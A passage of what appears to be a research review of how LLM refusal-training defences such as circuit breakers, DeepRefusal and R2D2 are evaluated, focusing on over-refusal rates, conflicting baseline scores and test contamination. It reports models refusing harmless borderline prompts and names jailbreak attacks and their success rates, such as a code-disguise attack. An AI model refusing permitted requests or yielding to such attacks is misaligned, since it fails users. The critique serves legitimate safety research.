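| LAT | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| CAT | – | 17.5 | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | 29.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 30.5 |

Circuit breakers had the lowest refusal rate on borderline prompts for every model except Mistral. Xie and colleagues explain that the method partly replaces refusing with suppressing harmful answers, so there are fewer refusals to count. That could explain a low rate from a keyword search, but their judge was instructed to count gibberish as a refusal. If it followed that instruction, disrupted answers raised the rate, and the circuit-breaker models did answer more of the borderline prompts.

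Two other explanations seem more likely. Circuit breakers have no toward loss, so training doesn't directly make refusals more probable. Their standard retain set also contains XSTest, so if Xie and colleagues kept it, the circuit-breaker models had trained on half of the test prompts. For DeepRefusal, they used different prompts for training and testing, though both sets came from the same two datasets.

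The table has no results for the original models, so it can't support Xie and colleagues' claim that DeepRefusal achieves safety without significantly increasing over-refusal. On Llama-2, over-refusal may even have fallen, since Coalson and Hong found that the original model refused 28% of their XSTest prompts. On Gemma, the refusal rate was 10 points higher with DeepRefusal than with plain refusal training.

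DeepRefusal had its lowest over-refusal rate on Mistral, where it refused only 8.5% of borderline prompts. But an attack that disguises requests as computer code succeeded against that model 73.5% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% on the other three models.

Partial refusals also make over-refusal rates ambiguous. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemma-2-9B without any defence completely refused 6.4% of the safe XSTest prompts and partly refused another 16.8%. Its over-refusal rate is therefore 6.4% or 23.2%, depending on whether partial refusals count. The published counts of partial refusals are not always reliable, either. For one defence on Phi-3.5-Mini, the full and partial refusals add up to 111%.

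### Conflicting baselines

The apparent loss from training also depends on the comparison model's score. Mazeika and colleagues gave Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 an MT-Bench score of 6.5, while Zou and colleagues gave it 7.60. Both papers report about 6.0 for R2D2, so its loss is 0.5 points (8%) in the first paper and 1.6 points (21%) in the second.

The text of the circuit-breaker paper gives the decline as "over 8%", but its table implies 21%. The smaller figure is close to the decline implied by the scores in the HarmBench paper. Zou and colleagues may have taken R2D2's score from that paper and graded Mistral themselves. If so, part of the 1.6-point gap would come from a difference in grading.

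Mazeika and colleagues call Zephyr-7B the natural comparison for R2D2, but on MT-Bench they compare R2D2 with Mistral's Instruct model. Xhonneux and colleagues tested both Zephyr and R2D2 and found a gap of 1.54 points. Testing the two models together avoids differences in grading between papers, but it doesn't remove the effect of Zephyr's additional preference training.

The choice of baseline also affects capability averages. Across six tests of knowledge and reasoning, Zou and colleagues report an average of 65.4% for Mistral's Instruct model and 61.2% for R2D2. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, accounts for 3.6 points of this 4.2-point gap. R2D2 scored 45.5% on it and the Instruct model 66.8%. R2D2 did better on MMLU and one other test. Because R2D2 started from the base model, the TruthfulQA gap may come more from how Mistral trained its Instruct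 model than from refusal training.

Papers report different baseline scores for Llama-3-8B, as they do for Mistral. For the original Llama-3-8B, Coalson and Hong report an MT-Bench score of 6.4, Xie and colleagues 6.89, Yu and colleagues 7.24, Le and colleagues 7.94, and Zou and colleagues 8.05. This range of 1.65 points is larger than most of the losses these papers attribute to training. Possible causes include differences in the version of the judging model, the system prompt and the maximum reply length.

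Score changes measured within one paper are more trustworthy than comparisons of scores from different papers. Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers lowered Llama-3's score from 8.05 to 8.00, and Xie and colleagues found a drop from 6.89 to 6.79. Both losses are small, even though the two papers' scores are more than a point apart. Comparing the original score from Zou and colleagues with the trained score from Xie and colleagues would give a loss of 1.26 points.

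### What a sound comparison would hold fixed

A sound comparison would start every method from the same model and test that model as well as the trained versions. It would also use the same retain set and refusal loss across methods to isolate the effect of the benign loss's form.

The models being compared should all use the same chat template, system prompt, judge and limit on reply length. The length limit also affects robustness scores. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates could change attack success by up to 30% under older, phrase-matching measures, so they fixed it at 512. Refusals should be counted by the same rule for every model, with separate counts for nonsense replies and partial refusals.

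The test prompts should come from sources that none of the methods trained on. They should include ordinary and borderline requests, each in several wordings, and enough of them to detect a realistic change. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 4% requires about 1,100 separate requests, if the two models' replies are treated as independent. Paraphrases of the same request add much less information than new requests.

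Comparisons of robustness also need to match methods on over-refusal, since a method can look better on one by doing worse on the other. Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with small classifiers that monitor an unchanged model's hidden states and stop harmful answers. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit-breaker model did. At a refusal rate of 6.2% on Llama-3, attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against circuit breakers and 6.8% of the time against the better classifier.

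The same approach would work for benign losses. A researcher could train each method with several values of $\lambda$, choose versions that match in how many ordinary and borderline requests they refuse, and compare their attack success rates and answer quality.
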